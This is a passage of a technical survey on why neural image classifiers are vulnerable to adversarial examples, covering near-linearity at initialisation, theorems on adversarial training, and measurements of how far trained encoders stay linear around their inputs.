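The experiments used ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, trained on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.001 to keep its weights near initialisation. A linear classifier fitted the perturbations perfectly throughout the network's training. It also classified perturbations of test images well, although no linear classifier fitted the original images well. Chance cannot explain the perfect fit, because there are 50,000 training images with only 3,072 numbers each.

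With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights moved much further and a linear classifier could no longer separate the perturbations perfectly, though it still did better on them than on the images. A two-layer classifier could still fit them perfectly. Using 5, 10 or 100 attack steps made little difference.

Separable perturbations are weaker evidence than local linearity. They show that the gradients at different inputs share a common component, but not whether the gradient stays constant over the length of an adversarial step.

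### Directions that the data never use

Training can leave some random weights in place even when it moves others a long way. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) study two-layer ReLU networks in which only the hidden weights are trained, on data from a low-dimensional subspace. They show that the trained network keeps large gradients at right angles to that subspace, and that small perturbations in those directions can fool it.

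Each training example x changes a unit's weight vector by a multiple of x, so the vector moves only within the subspace spanned by the training examples. In MNIST, for example, the weights on a corner pixel that is black in every training image never change.

Suppose that d = 10,000 and the data occupy a subspace of 1,000 dimensions. At an input where half the units are on, the part of the gradient at right angles to this subspace has a length of about √(½ × 0.9) ≈ 0.67, almost as long as the whole gradient at initialisation. This holds however far training moves the weights within the subspace, because their components outside it do not change. If training has raised the output to 5, the gradient predicts that a step of about 7.5 at right angles to the data will flip the output's sign. The input itself has a norm of 100.

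Melamed and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to use smaller initial weights, since making them a tenth as large also makes the leftover gradient a tenth as large. The second is L2 regularisation, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. The unused components then decay because the data never replenish them. If each step shrinks the weights by 0.01%, less than 1% of the unused components remains after 50,000 steps.

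### Why adversarial training can succeed near initialisation

Gao, Cai and colleagues proved in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) that adversarial training converges in very wide networks near initialisation. In their theorem for deep ReLU networks, each weight matrix stays within R/√k of its starting value. The loss under the attack used in training comes within ε of the lowest robust loss in that neighbourhood, where robust loss is the loss under the strongest allowed attack. With three ReLU layers, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the required width would be about 4 × 10^14 even if the unspecified constant were 1. The theorem does not show that the lowest robust loss is small, so every network in the neighbourhood could still be easy to fool.

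For two-layer networks with smooth activations, Gao and colleagues prove that the loss under attack becomes small. They assume that the neural tangent kernel can represent a function that fits the labels at every allowed perturbation of the training inputs. Wang and colleagues respond that this assumption may be false, because their theorem rules out robust networks in the lazy regime. Their argument sets aside some differences between the two settings, which they call "potentially unimportant".

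Differences in width do not resolve the conflict in general. Gao and colleagues derive an explicit width that is exponential in d, above the upper limit in the theorem of Wang and colleagues. But Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (*Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, 2020) proved that adversarial training reaches a low robust training loss at widths polynomial in d. Their assumption that the training inputs are well separated does not resolve the conflict either, since Wang and colleagues allow any input.

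The size of the perturbations also does not explain the difference. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues give 1/20 of the input's norm as the usual upper limit in practice, which is larger than 1/√d for any d above 400.

One of the differences that Wang and colleagues set aside turns out to matter. Gao and colleagues use the same pairing of hidden units as Hu and colleagues, which makes the initial output zero everywhere. Let u be a vector of length 1, and let training move the two copies of a pair's weight vector w to w + cu and w − cu. The pair then contributes a multiple of

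σ(w·x + c u·x) − σ(w·x − c u·x).

For any activation that never decreases, such as the ReLU, this has the same sign as u·x or is zero. If every pair moves in this way, the network gives the same answers as the linear classifier u·x, however small c is. Suppose the inputs have norm 100 and u·x is at least 50 for one class and at most −50 for the other. Then no perturbation shorter than 50 can flip the answer.

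Without the pairing, the initial random function remains, and the same movement adds a linear function to it. With d = 10,000 and u·x = 50, the added output is about C₀/4, while the random function has a gradient of length 0.7. For C₀ = 1, a step of length 1 or 2 still flips most outputs. For C₀ = 100, the added output is 25 and the total gradient has length about 0.87, so flipping the output takes a step of length about 29. In a network with a million hidden units, the weight vectors need to move by only 0.1% of their length to reach C₀ = 100.

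By this rough calculation, C₀ has to grow like √d before a network with ordinary random weights can become robust. This fits the experiment on full-size digits, where the change came at C₀ ≈ 25 and √d is 28. The theorem of Wang and colleagues keeps C₀ constant while d grows, so it doesn't cover networks whose C₀ grows like √d.

In the other positive results, the initial function is also small compared with the learned one. In the network of Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, the initial output shrinks as k^(−1/3), but the learned output need not. When the weights are rescaled to standard Gaussian, each weight vector may move by R/k^(1/6), which is much further than C₀/√k for a wide network.

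In *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, Li and Telgarsky (2023) multiply the output of a two-layer ReLU network by a small factor ρ. They prove that adversarial training with early stopping approaches the lowest adversarial test loss that any function can achieve, provided that training uses the strongest possible attack at every step. For n training examples, they set ρ = n^(−1/6). The initial gradient is then of order √d/n^(1/6) for inputs of dimension d and norm 1, so it becomes negligible only when n is well above d³, which is about 480 million for MNIST digits.

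In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) reach a similar conclusion for ordinary training. They find that lazy training can make two-layer networks less robust when the networks learn quadratic functions from unlimited data, because the random initialisation has the wrong scale.

### Vulnerability that training adds

Removing the initial function does not guarantee robustness. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, study deep, very wide ReLU networks that start with zero output everywhere and learn a smooth function from noisy data. The number of inputs d is fixed while the number of examples n grows. If training stops at the right time, the average squared error under perturbations of length r is of order

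r² + n^(−2s/(2s+d))

for d ≥ 2, where s measures the smoothness of the true function. No method can achieve a better rate. The r² term is unavoidable because the true function itself can change by an amount of order r over that distance.

If training continues until the network fits every noisy label, the error under attack is at least of order log(nr^d). About nr^d training points lie within the attacker's reach, and the attacker can move the input to the point with the largest label error. The logarithm appears because the square of the largest of N Gaussian errors grows like log N. In experiments with one-dimensional inputs, the error under attack first fell and then rose sharply as training continued. With five- or ten-dimensional inputs, it levelled off at a high value instead.

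This mechanism depends on having many training points nearby. With ten input dimensions, each ranging from 0 to 1, and r = 0.1, nr^d reaches 1 only at 10 billion examples. Images have far more dimensions, so the theorem explains little about them. Hou and colleagues leave open the case where the dimension grows. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) also links overfitting to vulnerability and extends its analysis to two-layer networks in the lazy regime. Hou and colleagues object that that paper's assumptions effectively reduce the network to a linear model.

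In high dimensions, a network can also become vulnerable by relying on too few features. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) analyses a dataset in which the first coordinate alone separates the classes by a margin γ, and the remaining coordinates together allow a margin of order √d. An infinitely wide two-layer network in the lazy regime learns to rely on the first coordinate. For γ = 7 and large enough d, its output at a training point becomes positive if an attacker raises that coordinate above 0.73, and negative if the attacker lowers it below −6.65, whatever the other coordinates are. The change needed does not grow with d, whereas an attack on a classifier that used the other coordinates would need a change of order √d.

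## Are fully trained deep networks still nearly linear around their inputs?

Trained image networks follow their linear prediction only over a very short distance. In November 2026, Szymkowiak and colleagues published measurements of seven such networks. Along random directions, the typical distance was less than a third of a gray level (the smallest step in an 8-bit image). Before training, two of the architectures stayed close to linear about 40 and 110 times as far. Tiny perturbations still fool the trained networks, but the step that would change the answer if the network were linear is usually too small, so the attacker has to compute a new gradient and step again.

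### Earlier tests on trained networks

Daniely and Schacham's 2020 theorem is about random networks, but they also ran a small experiment on trained ones. They trained fully connected networks with one to seven hidden layers of 100 neurons to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. The inputs had 784 coordinates and a norm of 28, so the scale in the theorem, ‖x‖/√d, was 1. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units.

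Training therefore left these networks as fragile as the theory for random weights suggests, to within a small factor. The experiment does not show that they were nearly linear, because gradient descent takes many small steps and can follow a gradient whose direction changes between them.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues more directly. Any straight line through input space can be divided into segments on which a ReLU network is exactly linear, and their algorithm finds where each segment ends. It first marks every point on the line where a unit in the first layer switches on or off. Between neighbouring marks, the layer's output also moves along a straight line, so the algorithm can repeat the procedure in the next layer.

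Sotoudeh and Thakur examined the lines that join MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images to adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method. The lines crossed many linear pieces. On one of the two datasets, normally trained networks had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit length along the attack direction as along a random one. They concluded that the linearity hypothesis rests on the false assumption that an image and its adversarial example lie in the same linear region.

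### Why crossing many regions is compatible with near-linearity

The number of boundaries on a line does not show how much the slope changes. In the random two-layer network with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 units, a random step of length 1 switches about 32 units but changes the gradient by only 8%.

A nearly linear network can also have an excess of boundaries along the attack direction. In the same random network, a step against the gradient switches about 45 units, which is 1.4 times as many. This ratio is close to the 1.36 in the trained networks, although the networks and the attacks differ.

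Another result in the same paper suggests that the number of linear pieces overstates the nonlinearity. On lines from a black image to a CIFAR-10 image, the largest network had about 14,000 linear pieces on average. Yet, excluding images that needed more than 1,000 gradients, about 270 evenly spaced gradients were enough to estimate the average gradient to within 5%. Either nearby pieces had similar gradients, or their differences largely cancelled in the average.

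Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the hypothesis needs only a roughly constant gradient. They compared the gradient at each image with the gradients in all the pieces on the way to the adversarial example, and found an average error above 250%. This is much stronger evidence against the hypothesis than the count of pieces. With errors that large, the gradient in these networks cannot stay nearly constant in a whole ball around the input, as Bartlett and colleagues proved it does in random networks.

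The output could still be nearly linear along the attack step. If the gradient changes by 2.5 times its own length, but entirely at right angles to the step, the output changes along the step exactly as the original gradient predicts. Checking whether this happens requires measuring how the output changes for steps of different lengths.

### Size ratio, mean cosine and departure scale

Szymkowiak and colleagues measured this response in image encoders, the parts of networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. In a classifier, a final linear layer computes the class scores from the embedding.

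Let Φ(x) be the embedding of image x, and let u be a direction of length 1. The input Jacobian J is the table of derivatives of every embedding coordinate with respect to every pixel value. It extends the input gradient to a network with many outputs. If the image moves a distance η along u, the linear prediction for the change in the embedding is ηJu, while the actual change is

Δ = Φ(x + ηu) − Φ(x).

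The size ratio compares how far the embedding moves with how far it should have moved:

r = (average of ‖Δ‖²) / (average of ‖ηJu‖²).

The mean cosine, c, is the average cosine of the angle between Δ and Ju. Both r and c are averages over a chosen set of directions, and both equal 1 for a linear encoder.

For a tolerance ε, the departure scale is the smallest η at which r leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1/(1 − ε), or c falls below 1 − ε. Most of the results use ε = 10%, so r must lie between 0.90 and 1.11 and c must be at least 0.90.

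This tolerance is stricter for length than for direction. Because r uses squared lengths, a response 6% shorter than predicted already counts as a departure. A cosine of 0.90 is an angle of 26 degrees, and a response of the predicted length at that angle differs from the prediction by about 45% of that length.

The seven main encoders are

- ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S/16, which learned from labelled images,
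- DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-V2-T, which learned from images without labels, and
- CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learned from images paired with text.

The set includes convolutional networks and transformers. Szymkowiak and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one from each class, and 17 perturbation sizes between 0.0066 and 66 gray levels. A perturbation of one gray level has a root-mean-square size of 1/255 of the pixel range. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, that perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 1.52.

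For each image, they drew 2,048 random directions in opposite pairs. Curvature can lengthen the response on one side of an image and shorten it on the other, and pairing the directions cancels this to first order. They also tested the method on artificial encoders with known departure scales. They detected no departure in a linear encoder, and their estimates for two nonlinear ones were within 2% of the correct value for every image.

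Attackers do not use random directions, so the measurements also cover the Jacobian's singular directions. These are ordered by how far the Jacobian predicts a perturbation along them will move the embedding, from the largest predicted change (the leading direction) to the smallest. The gradient of any class score is a weighted sum of these directions, and the weights tend to be larger for directions with larger predicted changes.

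### Before and after training

The table gives the median departure scales at 10% tolerance, in gray levels, for the three encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured before and after training.

| Encoder | Random directions, untrained | Random directions, trained | Leading direction, untrained | Leading direction, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.007 or less |
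| ConvNeXt-T | 13.2 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.027 |
| ViT-S/16 | 6.9 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 0.007 or less |

Before training, the linear ranges of the three architectures along random directions differ by a factor of about 50. ConvNeXt-T multiplies each block's contribution by a factor that starts at one millionth, so the untrained network is little more than a short stack of linear layers and normalisation steps. This probably explains its long linear range.

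For comparison, in a plain random ReLU network the gradient predicts a flip at an average distance of 0.8/√d of the input's norm. For a photograph with typical pixel values about half the maximum, this is about 0.26 gray levels. The untrained ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S/16 stay close to linear well beyond that distance, even along the leading singular direction. No theorem covers these two architectures, and their outputs may flip at a different distance, but their behaviour is consistent with local linearity at initialisation.

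After training, all three median departure scales along random directions lie between 0.12 and 0.16 gray levels. Across all seven trained encoders, the medians range from 0.05 for CLIP to 0.31 for DINOv2. Storing an image with 8 bits per pixel value introduces a rounding error of about 0.29 gray levels, so most of these encoders depart from their linear prediction within the rounding error. A tolerance of 50% extends the range, but only DINOv2's median exceeds one gray level, at 1.23.

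Results were similar for other kinds of images. For ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S/16, the medians were between 0.07 and 0.20 gray levels on two sets of unusual photographs and on computer-generated images. When the perturbations were restricted to smooth or finely detailed patterns, the medians were between 0.07 and 0.40 gray levels.

Depth matters much less after training than at initialisation. Szymkowiak and colleagues trained residual networks with 8 to 218 layers on CIFAR-10, three at each depth. At initialisation, the departure scale was almost exactly inversely proportional to depth (fitted exponent −0.98, 95% confidence interval −1.06 to −0.91), so the scale for the deepest networks was about 1/25 of that for the shallowest. The calculation of gradient correlations in plain ReLU networks gives the same inverse relation, although the residual networks also have skip connections and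 batch normalisation.

After training, the departure scale hardly varied with depth, whichever tolerance was used, while test accuracy rose from 87.6% at 8 layers to 93.1% at 218. The shrinking of the linear region with depth is therefore a property of random initialisation, so it cannot be used to predict whether a deeper trained network will be less linear than a shallower one.

### What happens beyond the departure scale

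As perturbations along random directions grow, trained encoders at first respond more strongly than predicted. The median size ratio peaks at perturbations of 0.66 to 3.7 gray levels, with peak values ranging from 1.3 for ResNet-50 to 8.0 for CLIP. At larger perturbations, the ratio falls below 1.

Szymkowiak and colleagues explain this by tracking the rate at which the embedding moves as the image moves along a line. The rate grows at first, which lengthens the total response. Its direction also keeps changing, so later movements add less and less to earlier ones. In the three encoders trained with labels, the correlation between the current rate and the starting rate is below 0.5 from about 0.3 gray levels onwards.

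Along the Jacobian's leading singular direction, where the encoder is most sensitive, the embedding moves much less than the Jacobian's linear prediction, even for small perturbations. At 1.17 gray levels, the median squared movement is at most 3.2% of the prediction, so the embedding moves less than a fifth as far as a linear encoder's would.

### How quickly training shortens the linear range

Szymkowiak and colleagues also followed a ConvNeXt-T through 128 passes over ImageNet. For the first third of the first pass, about 100 weight updates, the median departure scale stayed above 13 gray levels. Over the next 100 updates it fell from 16.2 to 5.1. It was 1.4 by the end of the first pass and 0.17 by the end of training.

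More than nine-tenths of the linear range therefore disappeared in less than 1% of the training, so this network could be described as near initialisation only for a very short time. The long linear range at the beginning resembles the early phase that Hu and colleagues studied, but they compared outputs across the data, whereas the departure scale is measured around a single image.

The labels affect the result too. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels memorised every training example, but its departure scale on test images was 2.5 times that of the same network trained on the true labels. With GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, the ratio was 3.2. Fitting the training data is therefore not enough to make the linear range as short as it is in networks trained on true labels.

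The effect depends on how the network learns the shuffled labels. When Szymkowiak and colleagues instead fine-tuned pretrained encoders on 1,000 images with shuffled labels, the departure scale stayed at 0.15 gray levels for ResNet-50, doubled for ConvNeXt-T and rose about fivefold for ViT-S/16.

### Robust networks with a short linear range

Adversarial training barely changed the linear range of ResNet-50 models. The median departure scale was 0.23 gray levels without it and between 0.20 and 0.23 with it, for models trained against perturbations with Euclidean length limits from 0.03 to 5. If nearly linear behaviour were the main cause of vulnerability, one might expect adversarial training to shrink the linear range, and if the training worked by smoothing the network, the range should grow. These results show neither effect.

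The slope was much smaller in the model trained with the largest limit than in the standard model. The mean squared change that the Jacobian predicts for a random perturbation was about 1,700 times smaller, which makes the predicted change about 40 times smaller in length. These models resist small perturbations because their outputs change slowly, although the linear approximation holds over no greater a distance than in the standard model.

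Adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel value raised ResNet-50's departure scale from 0.23 to between 0.38 and 0.46 when the limit was one, two or four gray levels, but lowered it to 0.09 when the limit was eight. A limit of four gray levels also roughly tripled the scale for ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S/16, to 0.42 and 0.77. Even the largest of these scales is far smaller than the perturbations used in training.

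Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained for robustness had up to five times fewer linear pieces along a line than ordinary networks, and described the robust networks as more linear. The later measurements only partly support this description. Fewer boundaries between pieces can go with a longer linear range, but the ResNet-50 models trained with Euclidean limits became robust without their linear range getting longer.

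### DeepFool and the one-step argument

The most direct test of the one-step argument uses DeepFool, an attack that treats the classifier as linear. It computes the gradients of the class scores at the image, finds the nearest point where the linear approximation changes label, and moves there, going 2% further to cross the boundary. This first step always succeeds on a linear classifier. If the label has not changed, DeepFool repeats the procedure from the new point.

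Szymkowiak and colleagues ran DeepFool on four ImageNet classifiers: two versions of ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt-T and a ViT-S/16. The first step changed the label in only 8.5% to 39.4% of images, depending on the classifier. The median size of this step was 0.06 to 0.13 gray levels, while the median departure scale in the same direction was at most 0.04.

Despite the short linear range, DeepFool usually succeeds within a few steps. It needed a median of two steps when the first step was up to three times the departure scale, and three or four when it was more than ten times that scale. For a typical photograph, a first step of this size is about 0.05% to 0.1% of the image's norm, compared with about 0.2% for the corresponding distance in a plain random ReLU network. The first step changed the difference between the two class scores by a median of 66% to 94% of the predicted amount, so the successful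 perturbation should be similar in size to the first step.

The success rate is low partly because DeepFool's margin is small. With an overshoot of 2%, the first step succeeds only if the score difference moves by at least 98% of the predicted amount. A response of 90% would be close to linear by most standards but leave the label unchanged. The two-layer proof allows for such shortfalls by using a step more than twice the length calculated from the gradient.

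For the same reason, the link between failure and the departure scale should be read with caution. First steps longer than the departure scale changed the label in at most 6.0% of images in three of the classifiers, and in 25.5% in ConvNeXt-T. Steps within the departure scale changed it in 57% to 90%. When the response is too weak, the departure scale marks the point where the embedding has moved less than 95% of the predicted distance. A step beyond that point will usually miss a target of 98%, so the definitions of failure and the departure scale partly guarantee the link.

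A single longer step might therefore succeed on many of these images, depending on how the response continues beyond the original step. In the wide random networks of the theorems, the gradient stays nearly constant well past the distance at which the classification flips. In the trained classifiers, the response usually departs from its linear prediction before the original step is complete, so a longer step is not guaranteed to make up the shortfall.

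The gradient is still a useful guide to direction, so an attacker who follows it can expect progress, though less than a linear network would give. ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar images, moves every pixel value by 0.357 gray levels to raise the classifier's confidence. On the same four classifiers, the confidence score moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images, but the median change was only 31% to 64% of the predicted size.

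These results have some limits as evidence about adversarial examples. Most of the measurements concern the whole embedding, which has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and use random or singular directions. A class score depends on only one combination of those coordinates, so it can follow its linear prediction even when the rest of the embedding does not. Only the DeepFool and ODIN tests measure linearity along the directions those methods use. All the measurements are on image encoders.

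### A small network that seemed to become more linear

*Neural Expansion* (October 2026) reports that training lengthens the linear range. It studies a fully connected MNIST network with hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units. Along each singular direction, it measures how far the input can move before the cosine between the last hidden layer's true output and its linear approximation falls below 0.95. Training increased this distance from about 0.2 to about 0.4 in the most sensitive directions, and from about 0.4 to about 1.2 in the least sensitive.

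The network and the task are much simpler than in the ImageNet experiments, which may explain part of the disagreement. Another important difference is that the test, as described, compares the predicted output with the true output, whereas the mean cosine of Szymkowiak and colleagues compares the predicted change with the true change.

Suppose the last hidden layer's output is a vector of length 10, and a perturbation is predicted to move it by 1 but moves it by 1 in the opposite direction. If both movements are at right angles to the original vector, the cosine between the predicted and actual outputs is still about 0.98, while the cosine between the two changes is −1. A direction in which the output barely moves can therefore pass the test in *Neural Expansion* however nonlinear the movement is. The longest ranges do occur in the least sensitive directions, so the result may show only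 that training makes the network less sensitive there, not that its response is more linear.

### Does gradient descent choose networks that are easy to fool?

If trained networks are not close to linear at the scale of an attack, their vulnerability needs another explanation. Frei and colleagues argue that results on random weights cannot explain it, because training changes the weights. They attribute it to gradient descent, which tends to find weights that leave the network vulnerable even when other weights would fit the same training data and make it robust.

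The argument starts from a known result about training with the logistic loss, a standard loss for yes-or-no tasks. Let θ be the list of all the weights, and let yᵢ, either +1 or −1, be the label of example xᵢ. Once gradient flow classifies all the training data correctly with a small enough loss, the weights grow without limit, but their direction approaches a stationary point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖², subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

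A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be a minimum. Roughly speaking, training favours networks with small weights that classify every example with a fixed margin.

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that if the training examples are nearly orthogonal, a network with one hidden layer is easy to fool at every such stationary point. For m examples of norm √d, split evenly between the classes, a perturbation of length on the order of √(d/m) flips the output at every training example. This perturbation is a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, subtracted from the positive examples and added to the negative ones.

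To see how much robustness is lost, take d = 10,000 and 2,500 exactly orthogonal examples of norm 100, half in each class. The linear function with weights (1/d) Σ yᵢxᵢ gives the correct output, +1 or −1, at each example. Its gradient has length √(m/d) = 0.5, where m is the number of examples, so a step slightly longer than 2 can flip the output's sign.

A ReLU network can do much better if each example has its own hidden unit. Unit i has weights 2xᵢ/d, a bias of −1 and output weight yᵢ. At example i, this unit outputs 1 and all the others output 0. The gradient has length only 0.02, and no perturbation shorter than 50 can flip the sign. Gradient flow does not lead to this solution. It approaches a network that need not be linear but, like the linear function, is sensitive to the directions of all the examples at once, and these many small sensitivities add up.

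The theorem holds for any width and any initialisation from which training succeeds. By contrast, in the result of Melamed and colleagues on directions in which the data have no component, smaller initial weights reduce the vulnerability. The theorem's main restriction is that the examples must be nearly orthogonal, so they cannot outnumber the input dimensions. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that the same kind of perturbation also changed almost all the predicted labels in much larger datasets.

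Frei and colleagues' theorem about clustered data has no such limit on the number of examples. With k clusters whose centres are nearly orthogonal, the trained network classifies new inputs correctly, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes the classification of most of them. For the same data, they constructed a network that withstands perturbations of up to √d/8.

The difference between these two lengths appears only in high dimensions. With d = 10,000, exactly orthogonal centres and noise of 0.01 per coordinate, the theorem's assumption allows at most k = 26 clusters. At k = 26, √(d/k) is about 20, even before any constant factors, while √d/8 is 12.5. As d grows, √d/8 increases much faster than the shortest perturbation the theorem can guarantee.

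*Feature Averaging* (2024) studies gradient descent on two-layer ReLU networks with similar data and describes the same mechanism in terms of features. The network tends to average many localised features, each fairly robust by itself, into one that separates the classes well but is easier to disturb.

This account explains vulnerability after training without requiring the gradient to stay constant around each input, but only part of it has been proved for deep networks. The result about the direction of the weights applies to any ReLU network in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant, which includes deep ReLU networks without biases. But the proof that the resulting networks are easy to fool relies on the network having a single hidden layer, and Frei and colleagues leave other architectures as an open question.

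Experiments suggest that the training method affects how well deeper networks withstand attacks. In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units one layer at a time. Each layer learned to control the distances between images of the same class relative to the distances between classes. On MNIST and a grayscale version of CIFAR-10, these networks were about as accurate as conventionally trained ones and lost accuracy more slowly as attacks grew stronger.

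This comparison used the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step and works best when the network is close to linear. A strongly nonlinear network can resist this attack and still have adversarial examples near its inputs that an attack with several steps would find.
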